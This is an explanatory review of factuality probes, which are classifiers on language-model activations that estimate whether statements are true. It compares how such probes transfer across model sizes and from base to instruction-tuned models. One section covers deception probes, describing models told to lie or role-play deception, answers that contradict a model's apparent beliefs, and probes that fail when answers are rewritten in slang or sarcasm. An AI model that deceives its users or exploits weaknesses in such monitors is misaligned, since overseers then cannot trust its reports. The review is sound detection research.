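# Do factuality probes transfer across model scale and instruction tuning?

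## What is a factuality probe, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

A factuality probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a piece of text to estimate whether the text is true. Training changes only the classifier, not the language model. Researchers began using these probes because language models produce false sentences as fluently and confidently as true ones, and asking a model whether it was right only produces more text from the same model. If the internal numbers differ between true and false statements, a probe could flag errors as the model writes them, with very little extra computation.

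Researchers developed most published probing methods on a few models, often with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models people use every day are mostly larger, and their developers have trained them further to act as assistants. Saying that a probe "transfers" to such a model can mean that the trained classifier works there unchanged, or that repeating the procedure on that model produces a new classifier that works. The literature often doesn't distinguish these claims, though one can be true when the other is false.

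### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta used in the earliest work on this subject, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

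Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The second is an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a plain neural network), which then transforms the vector at each token separately. Each part adds its output to the existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

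An activation is the vector at one layer and one token, so a single sentence has hundreds of them. A researcher can also read the output of one attention head or one MLP block before it is added to the residual stream. Every probe depends on a feature choice, meaning which layer, token and component to read.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the sentence "The earth is round" to explain the usual reasoning for probing a statement's last token. Tokens receive information only from the tokens before them, so the vector at "The" cannot contain anything about "round". The vector at "round" can draw on the whole sentence, so if the model computes anything about the statement's truth, that is the place to look. The choice of layer is less clear. Early layers deal with spelling and grammar, and the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token,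 which leaves a wide range of middle and later layers to choose from.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may well follow a question with a second question, as an exam paper would. All later training is called post-training. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, and produces an instruction-tuned model, also called a chat model.

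*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with fully instruction-tuned versions and with versions that have had only supervised fine-tuning. One set consists of Llama-3.1-8B, its official Instruct version, and a model that another group fine-tuned from the same base on the Tulu 3 dataset. Each tuned model comes directly from the base, so the Tulu 3 model is not an intermediate stage between the base and the Instruct version. Both start with the base model's weights and keep its number of layers and vector length, and all three models belong to one family.

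Chat models also normally receive their input inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show who is speaking. Comparing a base model with its chat version can therefore change both the weights and the input format, so a careful experiment separates their effects.

### The first probes, and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, set the pattern that much later work follows. They assembled 6,084 short statements, about half of them true, on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made the false statements by replacing the correct value with one from another row of the same table. For example, they paired a statement that hydrogen has atomic number 1 with a statement that it has atomic number 34. Their method, SAPLMA, runs each statement through a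 language model, records the activation at the last token, and trains a small neural network on these activations, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to output the probability that the statement is true.

They always tested the classifier on a topic that was not in its training data. Accuracy averaged 71% at the best layer of OPT-6.7b and 83% at the best layer of Llama-2-7b. Guessing gives 50%, and prompting OPT-6.7b with a few worked examples gave 54%. To check for memorisation, they also trained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels. It reached only 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. So the activations contained structure that correlated with the labels, but this does not show that the structure represented truth.

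Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, and got similarly good results on the original topics. They then tested negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the last layer, probes that had not been trained on scientific facts classified 82.6% of the plain scientific statements correctly, but only 40.8% of the negated ones. Accuracy on the negated statements was 37.3% at two slightly earlier layers. Guessing would score about 50%, so these probes were detecting something that stays the same when "not" is added, even though the truth of the statement changes. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that, for statements like these, it may be "close association". For example, Beijing is closely associated with China whether or not the sentence contains "not".

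More data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, and accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer. They argue that a probe learns to predict labels, so it could learn any property that coincides with truth in the training set, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". Better data can rule out some of these properties but not all, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth is already settled, and those tend to be commonly believed.

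The problem with negation can be fixed. *Truth is Universal* (2024), a study of lie detection, describes follow-up work in which a linear classifier trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on both kinds of statement about other topics. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones. Even with this fix, a probe might be tracking a property that resembles truth rather than truth itself.

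### Two linear probes, worked by hand

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is a neural network, but many later papers use a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a direction in the space of activations, which is where the phrase "truth direction" comes from.

Logistic regression computes

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

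Here x is the activation, w holds the weights, w·x is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training searches for the w and b that make

−Σ [ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ]

as small as possible over the training statements, with y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false. A confident wrong prediction costs a great deal under this formula.

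The mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark introduced, needs no search. Its direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and p(x) = σ(θ·x).

They first centre the data, that is, they subtract the overall mean from every activation, and then leave out the constant.

Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers. Three true statements give (3, 2), (4, 1) and (2, 0), and three false ones give (0, 0), (1, −1) and (2, 1). The true mean is (3, 1) and the false mean is (1, 0), so θ, the difference between them, is (2, 1). The overall mean is (2, 0.5). The probe scores the true statement at (3, 2) by subtracting the overall mean, which leaves (1, 1.5), and taking the weighted sum 2 × 1 + 1 × 1.5 = 3.5. The sigmoid of 3.5 is about 0.97, so the probe classifies the statement as true with high confidence. The true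 statement at (2, 0) scores −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38, so the probe wrongly classifies it as false.

Logistic regression finds a different direction for the same six points, (2, −1), which separates them without error and with the widest possible gap. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression converges to this widest-gap direction whenever a straight line can separate the data. The two probes therefore give the second number weights of opposite sign. True statements have a higher second number on average, but logistic regression gives it a negative weight because that separates the two difficult points in the middle.

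This is a small version of the complaint that Marks and Tegmark make. If some other feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts away from it. That may give the better classifier for this dataset and the worse estimate of the direction along which the model represents truth. They also offer a compromise for test data of the same kind as the training data:

p(x) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a summary of how the points scatter around their own class means. In the example it turns (2, 1) into (3, 0) and so ignores the second number altogether. With bell-shaped clouds of equal spread and unlimited data, they prove, this corrected direction is the one logistic regression finds.

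On the larger models studied, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. Two good probes on one model can therefore point in noticeably different directions, which matters when comparing directions between models. A working probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, a caution that Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) apply to probing in general in *Cognitive Dissonance*.

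### Ranking and thresholds

The table gives the mass-mean scores for the six points, before the sigmoid, and the same scores with 5 added to each.

| Activation | Label | Score | Score + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | true | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| (3, 2) | true | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| (2, 1) | false | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| (2, 0) | true | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| (1, −1) | false | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0) | false | −4.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy is the share of statements whose scores fall on the correct side of a threshold. With the threshold at 0 (a probability of 0.5), the probe classifies four of the six statements correctly, or 67%.

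AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a single threshold. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, define it using a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, so one can also compute it by counting pairs. For example, three true and three false statements make nine pairs. If the true statement scores higher in eight of them, the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

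In the last column, every score is above 0, so the probe classifies all six statements as true and accuracy drops to 50%. The order of the scores has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.89. Moving the threshold to 5 restores the earlier accuracy.

If further training added the same vector c to every activation in a model, each score would become θ·x + θ·c, the old score plus a constant. A probe from the earlier model would rank statements as well as before, but its old threshold could mislabel most of them. Subtracting the new model's mean activation would fix this without any labels, provided that the new statements contain a similar mix of true and false.

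Azaria and Mitchell encountered the problem within a single model. They tested their classifiers on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, 48.6% of them true. At the last layer the AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy at the standard threshold was only 62%, because the classifiers tended to label too many sentences true. They then used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, which averaged 0.87. With that threshold, accuracy on the rest was 71%.

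More recently, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on raw text to statements inside a chat template, using the same model. The AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. However, the scores shifted overall, so the paper reports gaps between groups of statements rather than absolute values. In the Llama model, the ranking fell to chance at layers 24 to 30, so we can't assume that a template only shifts the scores.

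A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements are true. For example, about 80% of the statements it rates as 80% likely to be true are true. A probe can have a perfect AUROC and still be badly calibrated, so a study that reports only AUROC doesn't show whether the probe could reliably flag false statements at a fixed threshold.

### Truth of a statement, correctness of an answer

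Papers use "factuality" for two targets. In some, the probe classifies a statement that the model reads as true or false. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false whichever model processes it. In others, the probe predicts whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. Marks and Tegmark study only statements and explicitly exclude question answering; a question followed by a one-word answer has no truth value in their sense.

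Researchers testing transfer can use one set of labelled statements with every model, because the labels depend only on the statements. When the labels instead grade a model's own answers, a researcher who moves to a stronger model must collect and grade new answers, because that model gets different questions wrong. Its remaining errors may also differ in kind from those the old probe learned to detect.

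In an intermediate case, Liu and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on question-answer pairs, but took the answers from datasets instead of having the model write them. They compared each probe's accuracy with that of asking the model directly. For GPT-J, which has about six billion parameters, the probe was right 71.0% of the time on CREAK, a set of factual assertions, while asking the model was right 50.4% of the time. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the figures were 62.5% and 61.8%. The probe's advantage clearly varies with the material, although Liu and colleagues used only one prompt per experiment and think better prompts exist, especially for CREAK.

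Azaria and Mitchell's results on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b are an early sign that results for one target need not hold for the other. For statements the model read, layer 20 gave the best accuracy, at 71%. For sentences the model wrote, accuracy at layer 20 was 60%, and layer 28 was best at 64%. Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for the change of layer. The written sentences were also vaguer than the templates. One, about hours of sunshine in Lima, is false for the year but true in winter. Part of the drop may therefore come from sentences that are harder to label as true or false.

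*Not One Belief* (2026) summarises later research on answers, which found that the signal is concentrated in the exact tokens of the answer and generalises poorly from one dataset to another. A model's activations may also encode the right answer while the model writes a wrong one. Still, probes trained on statements can carry over to questions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on plain factual statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, than probes trained on MMLU itself. That experiment used only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and doesn't show that statement probes always carry over.

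### What "transfer" can mean

In the oldest sense of "transfer", the model stays fixed and the data changes. Azaria and Mitchell tested this kind of transfer with held-out topics, and Levinstein and Herrmann tested it with negated statements. *Not One Belief* trains a probe on the first turn of a conversation, freezes it and applies it to later turns. None of these tests shows how a probe would perform on another model.

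In frozen-probe transfer, a researcher trains a probe on model A's activations and applies it, unaltered, to model B's. The fair comparison is with a probe trained on B, since truth may be easier or harder to read from B in general. Du and colleagues make this comparison by classifying the chat model's activations with both the base model's probe and the chat model's own.

A probe trained on one model can run on another only if their vectors have the same length, but matching lengths don't guarantee that it will work. OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b both use 4,096 numbers per layer, so a probe from one would run on the other without an error message. But the two models were trained separately, so there is no reason for the seventeenth number in one to correspond to the seventeenth number in the other. A base model and its chat version do have such a correspondence, because the chat model started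 from the base model's weights. How much further training weakens it is an empirical question.

Recipe transfer means using the same procedure to train a new probe on model B. Levinstein and Herrmann did this when they rebuilt SAPLMA for LLaMA 30b, and it has since become the usual way to reuse the method. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retrains the same 256–128–64 network for each model, tries six layers and keeps the best. *LUMOS* (2026) also tries a range of layers, picks the one with the highest AUROC on held-out data, and applies the classifier to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option.

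In both cases, the classifier type and the token position carry over, but the layer is chosen again for each new model. A strict test would fix the layer in advance, presumably by relative depth (the layer number divided by the number of layers), and measure how much accuracy drops. Azaria and Mitchell's results already gave reason to expect some drop. Their best layer was the 20th of 32 in OPT-6.7b and the 16th of 32 in Llama-2-7b, and they thought the best layer very likely depends on the model.

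The kinds of transfer also differ in how much labelled data they need. A frozen probe needs none from the new model, except perhaps a few examples to reset the threshold. A strict recipe needs a labelled training set. A loose recipe also needs separate labelled data for choosing the layer, because choosing it on the test set would inflate the result.

A frozen probe can fail on a new model even though the recipe works there, because the new model represents truth along a different direction. If an experiment changes the model and the dataset together, we can't tell which change made the probe fail. Du and colleagues therefore test every probe, including the chat model's own, on a dataset it was not trained on. The change of dataset is then the same for both probes, so any remaining difference in their performance comes from the change of model.

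## Do probes generalise better in larger models?

Most studies of model size train a new probe on each model and then test it on statements unlike those in its training data. They reuse the training method across models, but test each probe only on the model it was trained on. In Meta's 2023 Llama-2 family, probes generalised better to new data in the 13-billion-parameter (13B) and 70B models than in the 7B model. Later work supports part of this finding. It also shows that the mix of training data can matter more than model size, and that probes for correct answers or for deception don't clearly follow the same pattern.

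### From number comparisons to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark wrote true and false statements from fixed templates on three topics. Some statements place a city in a country, some translate a Spanish word into English, and some compare two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also wrote an opposite version for each topic, inserting "not" in the city and translation statements and replacing "larger" with "smaller" in the number statements. Two more datasets join pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark chose easy facts because researchers can't study how a model represents the truth of a fact it hasn't learned.

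They added three messier datasets from earlier work, including one of claims that GPT-3 had written and people had labelled. Some of its labels are debatable, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is marked true. A last dataset replaces factual claims with passages of text that end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. A probe trained on this dataset should learn to detect plausible text, so it serves as a comparison for the truth probes.

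Marks and Tegmark used five training sets: plain city statements, city statements with their negations, "larger than" comparisons, "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons together, and the plausible-text data. They trained each probe on a random 80% of one set and tested it on the remaining 20% and on the whole of every other dataset. They compared logistic regression and the mass-mean probe with contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. That method needs no truth labels, because it takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction along which the two members of each pair lie far apart. All the probes used activations at the punctuation mark that ends the statement, from a layer that Marks and Tegmark had located by swapping activations between prompts.

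Most strikingly, probes trained only on number comparisons of both kinds classified more than 95% of the Spanish-English translations correctly on the 13B and 70B models, whichever of the three methods produced the probe. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" does not resemble a claim about a Spanish noun, so the probes must have been using some property that the model's internal representations of comparisons and translations share.

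Marks and Tegmark used principal component analysis to plot the activations for number comparisons along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the token "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated clearly, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along a common direction for both kinds of comparison.

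Mass-mean probes also did worse than the other two types on the 7B model and about as well on the larger ones. This is probably because a mass-mean probe does not correct for other features when applied to new data, whereas logistic regression tilts away from features that overlap with truth. Strong surface features would therefore hurt the mass-mean probe more. Marks and Tegmark did not test this explanation.

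### Two features that compete

To explain the opposite directions, Marks and Tegmark suppose that a model represents two features that both correlate with truth in the training data. In the new data, one still correlates with truth, but the other correlates negatively with it. For city statements, the second feature could again be the association between city and country.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first for truth and the second for association. In a small model, association varies three times as much as truth:

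- "Beijing is in China" (true) has the activation (1, 3).
- "Beijing is in France" (false) has (−1, −3).
- "Beijing is not in France" (true) has (1, −3).
- "Beijing is not in China" (false) has (−1, 3).

A mass-mean probe trained on the two plain statements has the direction (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6). It gives the true negated statement a score of 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16 and the false one a score of 16, so it misclassifies both. Logistic regression would learn the same direction here and misclassify them too.

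The table repeats the calculation for models in which the two features vary by different amounts. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the direction learned from plain statements and the direction a probe would learn from negated ones. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

| Size of truth feature | Size of association feature | Direction from plain statements | Score of true negated statement | Score of false negated statement | Cosine similarity |
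|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (2, 6) | −16 | 16 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | (6, 2) | 16 | −16 | 0.8 |

If larger models represent truth more strongly relative to association, they belong further down the table and their probes handle negation better. The layers of the 13B model showed a similar progression. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite for plain and negated statements. In deeper layers the two directions were at right angles, and in still deeper layers they lined up.

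The example also shows why it helps to train on opposites. With all four statements in the training set, the mean of the true ones is (1, 0) and the mean of the false ones is (−1, 0). Association cancels out, the direction becomes (2, 0), and the probe classifies every statement correctly even in the small model. Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalised better after training on statements and their opposites. For cities, most of the gain came from negated translations. The gain from adding "smaller than" comparisons is more surprising, since little else in their data resembles a number comparison.

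They could not explain one exception. On the 70B model, mass-mean probes trained on cities and negated cities performed poorly on average, although those trained on both kinds of number comparison did well. According to the two-feature account, adding the negations should have helped.

### What wording alone can predict

If a statement's wording gives away its label, a probe could score well without using anything the model has computed. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training classifiers on the text alone, without a language model. Their inputs were counts of single words, word pairs and short strings of letters, weighted by how distinctive they were.

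Within a single dataset, this baseline was close to chance for most topics but reached 0.99 for "larger than" statements and 0.97 for "smaller than" statements. The numbers range only from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a statement that begins with "ninety" and contains "larger" is nearly always true. A probe's 99% score on held-out number comparisons is therefore very weak evidence about the model.

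Transfer between datasets is a harder test because word cues from one topic are mostly useless on another. The table shows Garg's baseline next to the accuracy of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes.

| Training data | Test data | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
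| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

For the first row, Garg calculates the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves as (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. So surface wording can't explain the transfer from numbers to Spanish words.

Plausibility is harder to rule out as an explanation in that row. The truth of a translation statement correlates at 0.95 with the probability that the 70B model assigns to the text, and Marks and Tegmark report that probes trained only on plausible text also did well on translations. For negated translations the correlation is −0.89, so a probe for plausible text would get most of them wrong. The probes in the second row were right 96% and 99% of the time, which makes that row better evidence than the more famous first one. With the same training data, the 70B mass-mean probe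 was almost perfect on negated translations, so the errors behind its unexplained failure must have come from other test sets.

The third and fourth rows complicate the claim about size. A probe trained only on plain city statements classified 75% of negated ones correctly in the 13B model but only 37% in the 70B model. For number comparisons, the 13B probe was right 7% of the time, nearly as bad as a classifier that reads only the words. It had apparently learned something like which number came first. The 70B probe was right 55% of the time, only a little above guessing, even though the plots for that model showed the two kinds of comparison separating along a common direction. Using a larger model did not reliably stop probes from learning a feature whose relation to truth reverses on new data, but the probes on both models did well when the training data contained opposites.

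Marks and Tegmark also measured whether the model uses the directions the probes find. They added each direction to the activations of false translation statements and recorded how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model becomes as confident as it is about true statements. With probes trained on plain city statements, the score for logistic regression rose from 0.13 in the 13B model to 0.55 in the 70B model, while the score for the mass-mean probe fell from 0.77 to 0.58. The probes had very similar accuracy on translations, so the large difference at 13B would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

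### Newer models and negation

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* repeated the negation test on a wider range of models. For each of six topics, it trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. The probes were logistic regression, mass-mean probes, a linear classifier that maximises the margin between true and false statements, and the neural network from SAPLMA.

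Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. It succeeded on four topics in each of Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and their chat versions, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the four types of probe performed almost identically. The study concludes that a consistent truth direction appears only in capable models, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found with negation were due to the language model rather than the probe.

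That conclusion is plausible, but the test is lenient. A topic counts as a success if the AUROC is above 0.5, which includes probes that would be useless in practice. Size alone also doesn't easily explain why Levinstein and Herrmann saw probes fail on LLaMA 30b, from the generation before Llama-2, while probes on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B passed on most topics. This is only a hint, because the two studies used different layers and training data. The tie between Llama-3.1-8B and the older, larger Llama-2-13B also suggests that size isn't the only factor.

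The Llama-2 results also fit poorly with the earlier ones. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, probes trained on plain city statements did worse at classifying negated ones in Llama-2-70B than in Llama-2-13B. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found an upward trend with model size, but it did not test Llama-2-70B, where the reversal appeared.

### Correct answers

Probes transfer even less well between datasets when they are trained to predict whether the model's own answer is correct. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters and had another language model grade them. They trained logistic-regression probes on seven datasets: three of general knowledge questions, one of reading comprehension, one of biology, and two of arithmetic or mathematical word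 problems.

Probes trained on one of three factual datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) worked reasonably well on the other two. Most other transfers failed, particularly those involving biology and mathematics. Neither training on all the datasets except the target nor searching for the best weighted combination of the other six probes fixed this. When the mix included the target dataset, performance came close to that of a probe trained on that dataset alone. The model evidently contains information that a linear probe can use for each task, but a probe trained only on other tasks doesn't learn to use it.

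Azizian and colleagues attribute this to the angles between probe directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better. The correlation was 0.59, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in how much performance dropped. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions from science questions, school biology and a test of common misconceptions in five models. No pair had a cosine similarity above 0.31.

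Azizian and colleagues call any cosine similarity below 0.5 nearly orthogonal. But their main model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. A value of 0.3 would be far from random and could reflect a modest shared signal, so the failed transfers are stronger evidence than the cosine similarities.

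These results are consistent with the success of the statement probes. A model may get an arithmetic question wrong because it miscalculates and a biology question wrong because it never learned the fact, so there is no obvious reason why one direction should detect both kinds of error. Azizian and colleagues tested only three small models, so their results leave open whether a larger model would represent the two kinds of error more similarly.

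### Deception in models of different sizes

Detecting deception is also different from detecting falsehood, because a model can state something false by mistake and can deceive someone with a true but misleading statement. Still, deception research offers a clean comparison of sizes within one recent series of models. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

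In the first of three datasets, the model answers factual questions after being told to be honest or to give false answers. The second uses role-play that calls for deception. The third, taken from the MASK benchmark, contains answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. The table gives the AUROC within and between datasets, and the last column is the average of all six transfers between datasets.

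| Parameters | Same dataset | Role-play to factual questions | Role-play to MASK | Average of six transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.98–1.00 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 4B | 0.98–1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 12B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 27B | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Within a dataset, the probes were almost perfect at every model size, so those scores couldn't have shown a benefit of scale. Transfer between datasets did not improve overall with size, and the largest model had the lowest average. Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception become more separate as models grow, but the individual results are irregular. For example, transfer from factual questions to MASK had an AUROC of 0.22 at 1B, 0.75 at 12B and 0.15 at 27B. Reading the layer that worked best for the target dataset did not help in either of the two larger models.

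The probes were probably detecting the instruction to lie, so their near-perfect scores may not reflect deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions, the model answered correctly despite the instruction, and the probes scored these answers just as highly as real lies. A factuality probe would have had to distinguish the correct answers from the lies.

Kumar's test of writing style gives the clearest evidence that training data matters. Probes on the 27B model fell to chance on answers rewritten in styles such as slang or sarcasm. When Kumar added four styles to the training data and tested the probes on four others, the average AUROC was 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model. More varied training data removed the larger model's apparent weakness, much as training on opposites fixed the problem with negation.

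Another 2026 test covered probes on five instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the probes' average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but the average over 30 transfers to other datasets was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. On the role-play dataset alone, held-out AUROC rose with size in the Llama models, from 0.86 at 1B to 0.94 at 8B, but this improvement did not bring reliable transfer. All five models were given answers written by a 70B model, so the test measured how they process another model's deceptive text.

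### Probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), though for another purpose. Both models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probes use part of that reasoning to predict which of four options the model will choose. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's final choice, even if that choice is wrong.

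One of their examples shows how this differs from a truth probe. When asked about the output of a line of Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 began by reasoning about Python 2. The probe predicted the Python 2 answer until the model identified the difference between the versions. A truth probe should have rejected that answer from the start.

Ordinary linear probes performed near chance on this task. Boppana and colleagues think a single token is unlikely to carry the answer at every point of a long chain of reasoning, so they used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token's activations. These probes worked well on held-out questions from MMLU. They also transferred to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and further training on 20 of its questions brought almost no improvement. This shows that a probe on a very large model can generalise to new and harder questions,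 at least when the format stays the same and the target is the model's next choice.

They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning. At the start of the reasoning, probes generally predicted the final answer better in larger models, but most of the difference came from the smallest and largest models. Probes performed near chance on the 1.5B model and well on the 671B model, while their performance was largely similar on the 7B, 14B and 32B models.

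### What else changes with size

Boppana and colleagues suggest that this result occurs because a larger model has more facts stored in its weights. If the model recalls an answer immediately, a probe can detect it from the start. The same explanation could apply to truth probes. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) describes a method that trains no classifier and picks the most truthful of several answers using selected parts of the MLP blocks. Its accuracy rose from 70.3% on Gemma-2-2B to 78.4% on Gemma-2-9B, and from 66.0% to 70.2% between the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama-2. The larger models may represent truth more clearly, or they may know more of the answers.

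One could control for knowledge by comparing models only on facts that all of them know. Marks and Tegmark's easy statements partly do this. But it is hard to check what a model knows, because asking it directly can underestimate its knowledge. Marks and Tegmark found that asking the model worked surprisingly poorly for classifying their statements, even with worked examples in the prompt.

Training data often changes with size too. Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B come from different generations, and the smaller DeepSeek models start from Qwen models rather than from DeepSeek-R1's base model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) sets out to vary size, but its 3B Llama model belongs to the 3.2 release and its 8B model to the 3.1 release. Comparisons within Llama-2 or Gemma 3 avoid most of this problem, but each describes only one series. Marks and Tegmark warn that their results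 may not hold outside Llama-2.

Larger models usually have longer activation vectors. In Gemma 3, the length grows from 1,152 numbers in the 1B model to 5,376 in the 27B model, so a linear probe on the larger model has nearly five times as many weights. Length alone doesn't produce a good probe. When *Probing the Geometry of Truth* replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, the probes' AUROC on held-out statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. But that control doesn't show how much extra length helps in a trained model.

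Finally, the choice of layer can distort a comparison between models. In Llama-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false city statements is opposite for plain and negated statements at one layer, but the same for both at another. If researchers probe only one layer in each model, they may test a small model at a layer before the directions align and a large one at a layer after, or the reverse. Testing transfer at every layer of both models would show whether the larger one represents truth more consistently or just reaches the same consistency at a different depth.

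## Does a probe trained on a base model work on its instruction-tuned version?

Du and colleagues applied probes trained on base models, unaltered, to the instruction-tuned versions, whereas researchers comparing model sizes trained a new probe for every model. On short factual statements, in 7B and 8B models, the base models' probes did about as well as probes trained on the tuned models themselves. In a 13B model, they did about as well on four of six topics, but on one of the other two they scored 16 percentage points lower.

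### Five topics for training and a sixth for testing

Du and colleagues used mass-mean probes and six sets of statements, about cities, Spanish words, inventors' home countries, animal classes, chemical element symbols, and assorted scientific facts. The sets range from 164 statements about animals to 1,496 about cities. For each test, they trained a probe on five sets and measured its accuracy on the sixth.

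All the Llama probes read layer 12 at the last token, and the Mistral probes read layer 13. Du and colleagues picked these layers by causal tracing. They ran a model on a false statement, replaced one activation with the corresponding activation from a true statement, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". The base model and its tuned versions responded to replacements in nearly the same places, so their probes could all use the same layer.

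The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B and its official Instruct version. The difference compares the two probes on the instruct model.

| Test topic | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 | +1.3 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 | +3.8 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 | +3.5 |
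| Animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 | −2.3 |
| Elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 | −1.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 | −1.6 |

Averaged over the six topics, the instruct model's own probe scores 92.7% and the base probe 93.2%. The differences on individual topics are small enough to ignore. The 2.3-point gap on the animal set amounts to about four statements, and the published tables have no error bars. The base probe can score higher because neither probe was trained on the test topic, so the instruct model's own probe isn't the best possible one for that topic.

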